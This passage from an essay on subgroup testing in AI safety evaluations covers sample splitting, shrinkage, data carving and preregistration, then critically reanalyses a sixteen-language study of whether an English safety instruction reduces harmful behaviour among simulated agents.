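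| 60% | 60% | 58% | 35% |
| 75% | 47% | 68% | 32% |
| 90% | 31% | 76% | 23% |

The best share is about 60%, but any share between 50% and 75% is nearly as good.

Yin and Small use simulation to find the best way to split the data. They take real outcomes from untreated people, add artificial treatment effects to some of them, and try every split from 1% to 99%. Their method selects among outcomes instead of subgroups, but the trade-off is similar. They recommend putting about 60% of the data in the test part to limit the chance of any false positive, and about 90% to limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the findings. In one passage, the paper applies these percentages to the planning sample, but its algorithm and results use them for the test part.

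Even the optimised split did not outperform Bonferroni on the full data in the paper's simulations of ordinary randomised experiments. With 200 matched pairs and 1,000 outcomes, 100 of them truly affected, Bonferroni found 35% of the affected outcomes and the split found 31%. The version of the split that limits the false discovery rate found 53%, but it allows more false positives. A fair comparison would apply the same looser standard to the full data, which the paper does not do. A simple split that tested only the best outcome found 1%, the most it could find, because one outcome is 1% of the 100 affected.

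Splitting did better than Bonferroni when the test allowed for hidden bias in who received the treatment. With a substantial allowance, splitting found 3.9% of the affected outcomes, compared with 3.0% for Bonferroni. This advantage matters less to an evaluator who decides which prompts receive the instruction. Yin and Small also applied the false-discovery version to 76 laboratory measurements from children exposed to second-hand smoke, using 154 matched pairs. With no allowance for hidden bias, it identified 14 affected measurements, including 13 that Bonferroni on all the data also identified.

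*Powerful Multivariate Sensitivity Analysis via Sample Splitting in an Observational Study* (Bekerman, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) uses a 25/75 split to test whether poverty affects any of several risk factors for heart disease in children, a question that suits splitting better. The planning sample determines the weight of each risk factor, and the test sample tests the single weighted combination. Searching all the data for the best combination would require a result 2.7 standard errors from zero with five independent outcomes and 4.8 with 25. A combination fixed beforehand requires only 1.645 in a one-sided test, or the equivalent of 1.90 after losing a quarter of the data to planning.

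In simulations with 300 pairs, Bekerman and colleagues' split method usually had more power than searching the full data, and its advantage grew as the number of outcomes rose from 5 to 25. The advantage was smaller when the outcomes were correlated or when there were 1,000 pairs. The simulated treatment affected every outcome to some degree, so even roughly chosen weights would capture some of the effect. Searching for one resistant subgroup is riskier because choosing the wrong one captures nothing. Bekerman and colleagues also warn that some forms of splitting do worse than a full-sample analysis even with unlimited data.

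An evaluator could use this approach to test whether an intervention's effect varies at all. Gringras's combined test of 15 interaction terms had a threshold of 25.0, so the best-fitting pattern of differences had to reach 5 standard errors. If the evaluator instead chose the pattern using the discovery part of the data, a one-sided test of it in the test part would require only 1.645 standard errors.

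### Sizing the test from a discovery estimate

The discovery part also gives an estimate of the interaction, but this estimate will usually be too large, like the significant estimates discussed earlier, because the evaluator chose the subgroup for its large estimate. Before using it to plan a study, the evaluator has to *shrink* it, which means pulling it towards zero by an amount that reflects how much of it is probably noise.

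Suppose the effects in ten languages have a standard deviation of 6.4 points in the discovery part, and each has a standard error of 5 points. The observed variance is about 41 and sampling alone would produce 25, so the true effects have a variance of about 16. The standard correction multiplies each language's difference from the average by the share of the variance that is real:

shrinkage factor = 16 / (16 + 25) ≈ 0.39.

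If the instruction lowers the harmful rate by 10 points in the other languages and seems to do nothing in the worst one, the estimated interaction is 10 points and the shrunken estimate is 3.9. As calculated earlier, about 1,800 prompts are enough to detect an interaction of 10 points when half of them are in the resistant language. Detecting an interaction of 3.9 points takes about 10,900 prompts. With 1,800 prompts and a true interaction of 3.9 points, the power would be only about 20%.

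The shrinkage factor is uncertain because, with only ten languages, the data in this example are compatible with true effects that vary by anything from 0 to about 11 points. If the observed variance is no larger than sampling would produce, the shrunken estimate is zero and gives no basis for choosing a sample size. The evaluator can then plan for the smallest difference that would change a decision, such as whether to release the model in that language.

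Other corrections use the selection rule. Fithian and colleagues cite methods for estimating the effects of genes that passed an initial significance threshold and the effect of the best-performing drug in a trial.

Replication studies suggest a cruder rule, which is to halve the discovery estimate. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, cites a 2015 project that repeated published psychology studies. 97% of the original studies reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did, and the effects were about half as large. Halving the estimate in the example from 10 points to 5 raises the number of prompts needed from 1,800 to about 6,700.

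### Methods that discard less information

A split-sample test ignores the discovery data, although choosing the subgroup used only some of the information in it. If a subgroup was chosen because its estimate passed a cutoff, the amount by which it passed is still unused evidence. Fithian and colleagues propose *data carving*, which combines this leftover evidence with the test data. The test measures how surprising the full dataset is among datasets that would have led to the same choice.

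*Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of such methods, divides a dataset's information into what the selection used, what remains in the discovery part, and what is in the test part. Splitting uses only the information in the test part, while carving also uses what remains in the discovery part, which can be substantial. Suppose the discovery part is half the data, the true interaction is 1.98 times its standard error in that half, and a subgroup is selected for testing if its estimate there is more than one standard error from zero in the expected direction. On average, about 62% of the discovery part's information about the interaction then remains.

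Carving helps most when the test part is small. In one set of simulations in *Carving model-free inference* (2018), where the fresh data amounted to about a third of the sample used for selection, carving produced confidence intervals 22% to 38% shorter on average than splitting.

Carving is also harder to carry out. The two parts are no longer independent once both contribute to the test, so standard software does not give valid results. The analyst also has to state the selection rule precisely enough to calculate which other datasets would have led to the same choice. That is possible for "the language with the lowest effect" but not for a pattern someone noticed while reading. *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (2022) shows that splitting and carving are both *inadmissible* in general for limiting the chance of any false positive, meaning that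 some other method is never worse and is sometimes better. But it also notes that splitting leaves the search completely unconstrained, which is the main attraction of splitting for an evaluator exploring thousands of answers.

Gao's method avoids a random split when the subgroup depends on a cutoff. It assumes that a treatment's effect rises with some measured quantity, such as the number of hormone receptors in a tumour:

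1. Sort the patients from the lowest value to the highest.
2. Reveal who received the treatment, one batch of patients at a time, and estimate the effect in each batch.
3. Stop when the estimated effect becomes positive, and take that value as the cutoff.
4. Test the treatment on everyone above the cutoff.

The choice of cutoff uses only the treatment assignments of patients outside the selected group, so the test can use everyone inside it. In simulations with 200 to 600 people, the method had about as much power as a test of the right subgroup specified in advance. In a trial of hormone therapy for breast cancer with 439 patients, it selected those with at least one receptor and gave a p-value of 0.0016. Testing 19 possible cutoffs with a Bonferroni correction selected the same group, with a p-value of 0.017. A random 50/50 split selected a smaller group and gave a p-value of 0.41, though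 another split might have given a very different p-value.

An evaluator could sort languages by how much training text they have and look for the level above which an instruction works. A significant result would support using the instruction in languages above that level, but it would not show that the instruction fails in languages below it.

Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Powerful randomization tests for subgroup analysis*, still split the data in two but choose carefully which people go into each part. Their method, AdaSplit, uses one part to model how the treatment effect varies between people, then uses the model to reduce noise in the test on the other part. When a person's outcome makes it easy to guess whether they received the treatment, the model can use the guess in place of the real assignment, so AdaSplit tends to save that person for the test. AdaSplit chooses the split and builds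 the model without using the real assignments of people in the test part, which keeps the test valid.

In simulations with 500 people in five equal subgroups, all of which benefited on average, AdaSplit detected 96% of the subgroup effects. A random 50/50 split detected 55%, and testing each subgroup on all its data without a model detected 27%. With twice the noise variance, the figures were 81%, 40% and 21%. The random split did better than the test on the full data because it used a model that removed so much noise. But the comparison favors both split methods because the test on the full data didn't adjust for people's characteristics. The average effect was also as large as the standard deviation of the noise, and the model had the same linear form as the process that generated the data.

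In data from a blood pressure trial with 8,746 participants in eight subgroups, AdaSplit found significant effects in two subgroups and the other methods found none. The significance threshold allowed a 20% chance of at least one false positive, much looser than usual.

AdaSplit tests subgroups that researchers have defined in advance and does not find new ones. It tests whether a treatment works within each subgroup, and Zhang and Gao designed it for trials in which each person receives only one treatment. An evaluator would have to adapt it to prompts that are run both with and without an instruction. More generally, evaluators can use the discovery part of the data both to look for a subgroup and to fit a model of which prompts are difficult, which can make the later test more precise.

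### Fresh prompts for the test part

In medicine, splitting the data leaves fewer patients for each step, and recruiting more is slow. An evaluator of language models can often use the whole original dataset to find a subgroup, then create new data to test it.

New answers to the old prompts are the easiest to collect, but using them has the same problem as splitting the data by answer, so they can support only a claim about those prompts. A claim about role-play requests in one language, for example, needs new prompts from new families, because a paraphrase of an old prompt would probably share its peculiarities.

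The evaluator can also oversample the chosen language. If the original data were spread evenly over ten languages, a new set with half its prompts in the chosen language gives the same power with 36% as many prompts. Suppose the original data would detect the interaction with 80% power in a single uncorrected test. Searching all the original data picks the right language about 87% of the time, so following the search with a fresh test at 80% power gives an overall power of about 70%, using 1.36 times the original data in total. Bonferroni-corrected testing with the same total number of prompts, spread evenly over the languages, has a power of about 68%. Collecting fresh prompts therefore removes the disadvantage that splitting had with a fixed dataset.

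The new prompts must differ from the old ones only by chance. If the person or model writing them knows which subgroup looked resistant, they may unintentionally make that subgroup's prompts harder. The same procedure should produce the prompts for both the subgroup and the comparison group, ideally without the writer knowing the hypothesis. The model under test must also stay the same. Vaccaro notes that providers may change a model's behaviour without changing its name, and such a change between discovery and test could look like a failed replication.

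### Registering the test before running it

When experiments are cheap, researchers can easily run a test many times and report only the successful run. Vaccaro simulated *anchoring*, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence a later estimate, across 2,430 combinations of model, wording and analysis. Depending on the combination, models appeared to show strong anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse effect.

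Vaccaro's paper, published in June 2026, proposes a template for *preregistration*, the practice of publicly committing to hypotheses and methods before collecting data. Researchers who use the template record:

- the exact version of each model, its settings and the full text of every prompt;
- how many prompts and models they tried during development, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses;
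- which analyses test a hypothesis and which are exploratory;
- the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it;
- the instructions and version of any model used as a judge, and how they will treat refusals and malformed answers;
- a statement that data collection has not begun.

The template also allows studies in stages if the rules for moving from one stage to the next are fixed in advance, which suits a split-sample search. Before the discovery stage, an evaluator could register that the language with the smallest effect will go on to the test stage if its shrunken interaction is at least 3 points, and that the test will have 80% power for an interaction of that size. A search without a fixed rule can count as exploratory, and the evaluator can register the test that follows separately.

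John Horton and colleagues have questioned whether preregistration is worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it more necessary, because nothing else discourages researchers from trying many versions. This is persuasive for a subgroup search, because a significant result is weaker evidence when researchers have tried more versions. But a registration cannot prove that nobody ran the test beforehand, and Vaccaro accepts that dishonest researchers can lie. The low cost partly remedies this, since another team can write new prompts that fit the registered definition of the subgroup and repeat the test.

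## Eight languages in which a safety instruction did not help

Registering a hypothesis between two stages of data collection protects a test only if the test excludes the data that suggested the hypothesis. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (Fukui, 2026) summarises four earlier studies of whether a safety instruction works equally well in every language. The largest covered sixteen languages in two stages. Fukui concluded that the instruction reduced harmful group behaviour in eight languages, and in the other eight either failed to reduce it or made it worse.

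### The simulations and the index

Hiroki Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, simulated conversations among ten agents who played residents of a closed facility. In the first three studies, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ran all ten agents. Over 15 turns, an authority demanded sexual disclosures, forced intimacy, punishments for anyone who refused and, finally, the expulsion of one resident into freezing weather. The agents could speak to the group or write private thoughts.

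The safety instruction told an agent to refuse harmful or coercive demands and to treat human dignity as inviolable. Fukui gave it to none, some or all of the ten agents. The instruction was always in English, whatever language the agents spoke.

The main outcome is an index of "collective pathology":

index = z(private monologue) + z(sexual words) − z(protective words).

Each z is a run's distance from the average, in standard deviations, and a higher index is meant to indicate a worse outcome. Each run is a conversation of about 150 utterances and counts as one observation.

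Software counted sexual and protective words using lists of roughly 30 to 40 terms of each kind per language. These counts do not distinguish an agent who joins in a sexual conversation from one who names a sexual demand in order to refuse it. Fukui argues that errors in the lists do not bias comparisons within a language, because the same list applies with and without the instruction. But the instruction is meant to change the agents' vocabulary, so the errors may not cancel out. For example, an agent who merely repeats the word "dignity" from the instruction may score as protective.

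Another of Fukui's keyword measures had a large error in Japanese. It compared references to the group with references to individuals, but it counted *minasan* ("everyone") as a person's name because the word ends in *-san*. Correcting this changed the ratio for one model from 1.4 to 1,555.

### Opposite effects in English and Japanese

Study 1 had 150 runs, 15 for each combination of two languages and five proportions of instructed agents. The table gives the average index.

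| Agents with the instruction | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +1.27 | −0.52 |
| 20% | +0.32 | −0.34 |
| 50% | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| 80% | −0.39 | +0.25 |
| 100% | −1.22 | +1.00 |

Between 0% and 100%, the index fell by 2.49 in English and rose by 1.52 in Japanese. The published standard deviations give standard errors of 0.48 and 0.70. The effects differ by 4.01, or 4.7 standard errors, which is strong evidence of an interaction in this model and scenario.

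The evidence that the instruction did harm in Japanese is much weaker. That effect is 2.2 standard errors from zero (p = 0.038). Fukui had not registered the study and describes the reversal as unanticipated. All four hypotheses from a pilot had failed. Study 3 repeated the two extreme conditions in Japanese with 15 runs each, and the index rose again, by 0.53 standard deviations compared with 0.77 in Study 1. The repeat alone has a p-value of about 0.15.

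Fukui's explanation is that protective speech in Japanese consists mostly of appeals to group harmony, which do nothing for the person under threat. Such appeals made up about 89% of protective utterances in Japanese, compared with 41% in English. But the software gave group harmony priority when an utterance matched several categories, which inflates the share. A simpler explanation is that the model follows an English instruction less well when it is speaking Japanese. Fukui accepts that the studies cannot exclude this, and testing it would require a condition with the instruction in Japanese.

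### Sorting the languages by their own results

Study 2 extended the experiment to sixteen languages. In Stage 1, either none or all of the agents had the instruction, with 15 runs per condition in each language (480 runs). Fukui then divided the languages into eight that had a higher index with the instruction and eight that had a lower one. Stage 2 added groups in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the agents had the instruction (720 runs). Removing 26 duplicates left 1,174 runs in total.

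Fukui reports that the two groups of languages in Stage 1 were completely separated (p < 0.001), with a distance of 2.66 standard deviations between them. Neither figure is evidence of two kinds of language. Any eight positive numbers are completely separated from any eight negative ones, so every such split gives the same p-value. Splitting a single normal distribution at its mean also produces a separation of about 2.65 standard deviations, as calculated earlier for prompts sorted by their measured effects.

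Fukui also tried 27 weightings of the index's three parts and found a significant separation each time. These checks reuse the same runs and sorting, so they cannot reveal the problem.

The effects in the supplementary table also usually don't match the averages listed there, even though each language's effect is defined as the average index at 100% minus the average at 0%. In the table below, the first column of numbers gives Fukui's effects, and the other two are recalculated from the published averages. The last column is the slope of a straight line through all five proportions, which uses both stages.

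| Language | Effect as listed | 100% minus 0%, recalculated | Slope over all five proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | +1.87 | +0.19 | +0.20 |
| Italian | +1.52 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| French | +1.23 | +0.44 | +0.38 |
| Japanese | +0.77 | +0.21 | +0.31 |
| Arabic | +0.69 | +0.12 | +0.47 |
| Thai | +0.31 | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| Chinese | +0.28 | +0.33 | +0.08 |
| Korean | +0.15 | +0.17 | +0.08 |
| Portuguese | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.27 |
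| Spanish | −0.39 | −1.04 | −1.20 |
| Polish | −0.47 | −0.51 | −0.49 |
| German | −0.58 | −0.35 | −0.22 |
| Swedish | −0.72 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Turkish | −1.64 | −0.27 | −0.05 |
| Russian | −1.83 | −0.69 | −0.66 |
| English | −2.49 | −1.03 | −0.92 |

The listed and recalculated effects always have the same sign but often differ in size. Dutch, for example, has the largest harmful effect in the listed figures and a negligible one in the recalculated figures.

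At least two of the listed effects seem to come from Study 1. The English figure, −2.49, equals the difference between Study 1's English averages. The Japanese figure, +0.77, equals Study 1's effect in standard deviations, a different unit. Study 2 standardised its scores differently, so a fresh calculation would be unlikely to reproduce either number to two decimal places. This does not prove that Fukui reused the runs, and the total of 1,584 runs counts the two studies separately.

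The recalculated effects are probably correct, because they reproduce the reported separation of 2.66 exactly, along with the group averages in Fukui's breakdown of the index. The listed effects give a separation of 2.62. The two sets of effects are very different, but they give almost the same separation because sorting produces it in both.

### Testing for variation before naming groups

Before dividing languages into groups, a researcher should test whether an effect varies between them by more than chance. *Measuring the semantic priming effect across many languages* studied how much faster people recognise a word after seeing a related one, with 25,163 participants in 19 languages. It compared statistical models with and without a term for differences between languages. The term improved the fit, which is evidence of real variation, and the test didn't require dividing the languages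 into types.

Answering the same question for the safety instruction requires the sampling error of its effect in a single language. With 15 runs in each condition, that error is √(2/15), or about 0.37, times the standard deviation between runs.

The only published standard deviations for the listed effects come from Study 1, and they imply a sampling error of about 0.60. The effects have a spread of 1.21, twice as large, so on these figures chance could not plausibly explain the variation. Even so, ten of the sixteen languages have effects within two standard errors of zero and cannot be confidently placed in either group.

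The recalculated effects lead to a different conclusion, that the differences between languages could be due to chance. Fukui gives no standard deviations for Study 2, but the size and p-value of the reported interaction imply a standard deviation of about 1.1 among runs in the same condition. The published correlations between the parts of the index imply nearly the same value. The sampling error of each language's effect is then 0.41, and the observed spread of effects across languages is 0.46. If the instruction worked equally well in every language, a spread at least this large would occur about 23% of the time.

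Using the slopes from both stages is somewhat more precise. Their spread is 0.47, the sampling error is 0.38 and the p-value is about 0.09. The best estimate of the standard deviation of true effects between languages is about 0.3, but anything from 0 to 0.6 is compatible with the data. All of this assumes that runs vary equally in every language, which could be checked in the original logs.

Only the recalculated slopes for Spanish (3.2 standard errors) and English (2.4) differ significantly from zero, and only the Spanish slope would after a Bonferroni correction for sixteen languages. The instruction helped in both languages. Among the eight languages in which it did not help, Arabic comes closest to significance, at 1.3 standard errors. English is the only language that stands out in both the listed and the recalculated figures, and Study 1 also supports the English result.

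Separate runs allow another check. If some languages really respond better than others, those with larger falls in Stage 1 should also show larger falls between the 30% and 70% conditions of Stage 2. The correlation across the sixteen languages is 0.35 (p ≈ 0.19), and it drops to 0.10 without Spanish.

### The interaction test that included Stage 1

Fukui's main evidence for two groups is an interaction test. As the proportion of instructed agents rose from 0 to 1, the index fell by 0.49 in one group and rose by 0.20 in the other. The reported interaction is 0.684 (p = 0.0003). Fukui registered both the grouping and the test before Stage 2 began.

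The published averages show that the test used both stages. Fitting a line through all five proportions gives slopes of −0.49 and +0.20, exactly the reported values. The three Stage 2 proportions alone give −0.25 and +0.27.

Registration stopped Fukui from changing the groups after seeing Stage 2, but the Stage 1 runs used to form the groups were still included in the test. The split-sample procedure avoids this error.

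The overlap matters more than you would expect from the number of runs. Stage 2 supplied 60% of the planned runs but only 14% of the information about the slopes. A slope depends mainly on the extreme conditions, which were all in Stage 1.

If the instruction had the same effect in all sixteen languages, sorting them by the sign of their Stage 1 results would still create an average gap of about 0.65 between the groups. The observed gap was 0.72. With Stage 2 added, the interaction would average about 0.56, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.003. The interaction would be significant at the 5% threshold more than nine times in ten, and at least as large as the reported one about one time in six.

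The clean test uses only Stage 2 data, with the languages grouped by their Stage 1 results. Recalculated from the published averages, the interaction is 0.52 (standard error 0.51, p-value about 0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to +1.51), which is in the predicted direction. The change between 30% and 70% also has the predicted sign in 12 of the 16 languages, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time. This hints at real differences, but several of the changes are close to zero, and the interaction test, which accounts for their size, provides little evidence of a difference.

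This clean test had only 27% power to detect an interaction of 0.69, too little to settle the question. Fukui chose the intermediate proportions to look for a threshold in the instruction's effect, and they suited that purpose. Repeating the two extreme conditions, 0% and 100%, would have been a better way to confirm the groups. A second set of 480 runs under those conditions, analysed separately, would have had 92% power to detect the same interaction, with 240 fewer runs than Stage 2 used.

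The true gap is probably much smaller than 0.69, though. Shrinking the Stage 1 gap to allow for sampling error reduces it to about 0.2. Detecting a gap of that size with 80% power would take about 122 new runs per condition in each language, or roughly 3,900 in total.

### No clear benefit is different from harm

Fukui describes the results as "alignment backfire", in which a safety measure increases the harm it is meant to prevent. For the eight languages as a group, the reported slope of +0.20 was not significant, with a standard error of about 0.13 and a 95% interval from −0.06 to +0.46. Selecting languages for this group because their effects were positive also biased the slope towards harm. Fukui accepts that the two groups do not mirror each other, and calls the pattern an "asymmetric failure" in which the instruction works in one group and has no effect in the other.

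The evidence does not support even the claim that the instruction had no effect in these eight languages. In Stage 2, which did not influence how the languages were sorted, their slope has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to +1.0, which includes a benefit almost as large as the one reported for the other group. The experiment found no clear benefit in these languages. It did not clearly establish an average benefit across all sixteen either, since the average slope is −0.15, with an interval from −0.33 to +0.04.

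Breaking the index into its parts weakens the claim of harm further. The table gives the change in each part between 0% and 100%, averaged over the languages in each group.

| Part of the index | Eight languages with a higher index | Eight languages with a lower index |
|---|---|---|
| Private monologue | +0.50 | −0.06 |
| Sexual words | −0.23 | −0.20 |
| Protective words | +0.08 | +0.27 |
| Whole index | +0.19 | −0.53 |

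In the supposedly harmed group, the agents used fewer sexual words and slightly more protective ones, both improvements. The index rose only because they wrote more private monologue. Fukui interprets the extra monologue as withdrawal from the group, by analogy with patients in group therapy. It could also mean that the agents thought more before they spoke. An evaluator worried about sexual content would conclude that the instruction worked about equally well in both groups.

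A second index, of "dissociation", adds the protective words and subtracts the sexual ones:

index = z(private monologue) + z(protective words) − z(sexual words).

Fukui reports that the instruction raised this index in 15 of the 16 languages. An instruction that makes agents more protective and less sexual raises the index by definition, and those two changes account for the whole rise in the group where the instruction worked. Fukui instead treats the rise as a hidden downside of safety.

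Fukui also suggests that dissociation rises more in languages from countries that accept greater inequality of power, with a correlation of 0.47 (p = 0.064). The registered criterion for support was a correlation above 0.3, which unrelated measures would meet about 13% of the time with sixteen languages. The hypothesis also came from the Stage 1 runs, whose data are included in the correlation. With sixteen languages, 80% power requires a true correlation of about 0.65.

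### The check on other models

Study 4 gave the same instruction to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B in English and Japanese. It had 80 runs, ten for each combination of model, language and condition. Effects are in standard deviations, with 95% intervals in brackets. The Llama figures come from Study 1.

| Model | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.84 (−3.24 to −1.06) | +0.77 (+0.06 to +1.92) |
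| GPT-4o-mini | −1.21 (−2.38 to −0.45) | −0.50 (−1.27 to +0.37) |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | −0.62 (−1.64 to +0.21) | −0.14 (−1.10 to +0.68) |

The index fell in English for all three models, though not significantly for Qwen. It did not rise in Japanese for either new model, and Fukui concludes that the Japanese backfire is specific to Llama.

That conclusion is a claim about an interaction, and the study was small for testing one. The Japanese effects in Llama and GPT-4o-mini differ by 1.27 (p ≈ 0.03), and those in Llama and Qwen differ by 0.92 (p ≈ 0.12). Neither difference would be significant after correcting for two comparisons. Fukui put the power to detect an effect of 0.8 at about 72%, but an ordinary two-sided test with ten runs per condition has about 40% power to detect an effect of that size.

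The study also could not show whether the instruction works less well in Japanese than in English for the new models. The difference in its effect between the two languages is 0.71 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.47 for Qwen, each with a standard error of about 0.65. Detecting a difference of 0.7 with 80% power would take about 64 runs per condition in each language, or 256 runs per model.

Fukui had planned to check that the instruction increased protective words by at least 20%. Not all four combinations of model and language passed, and GPT-4o-mini used 26% fewer protective words in Japanese. For Llama, the main text reports increases of 63% in Japanese and 141% in English, while the supplement gives 2% and 28%. By the supplement's figures, Llama would also have failed the check in Japanese. The apparent resistance in Japanese might then reflect an instruction that barely changed the agents' protective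 speech.

Later studies give little support to a general effect. Fukui's study covered more than 600 runs with four models and several kinds of ethical instruction. GPT-4o-mini, Qwen and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 did not reproduce Llama's Japanese pattern on the dissociation index. Fukui reports a full replication for Llama, but those runs came from the earlier work that suggested the hypotheses, so they are not an independent test.

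*Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) tested a very similar instruction in a similar scenario, using 150 runs with Sonnet 4.5. The instruction had no significant effect on dissociation (p = 0.379). This null result is more informative than most because, with 75 runs per condition, the 95% interval excludes effects larger than about 0.5 standard deviations in either direction. The average effect in the sixteen-language experiment with Llama was about 0.65 standard deviations.
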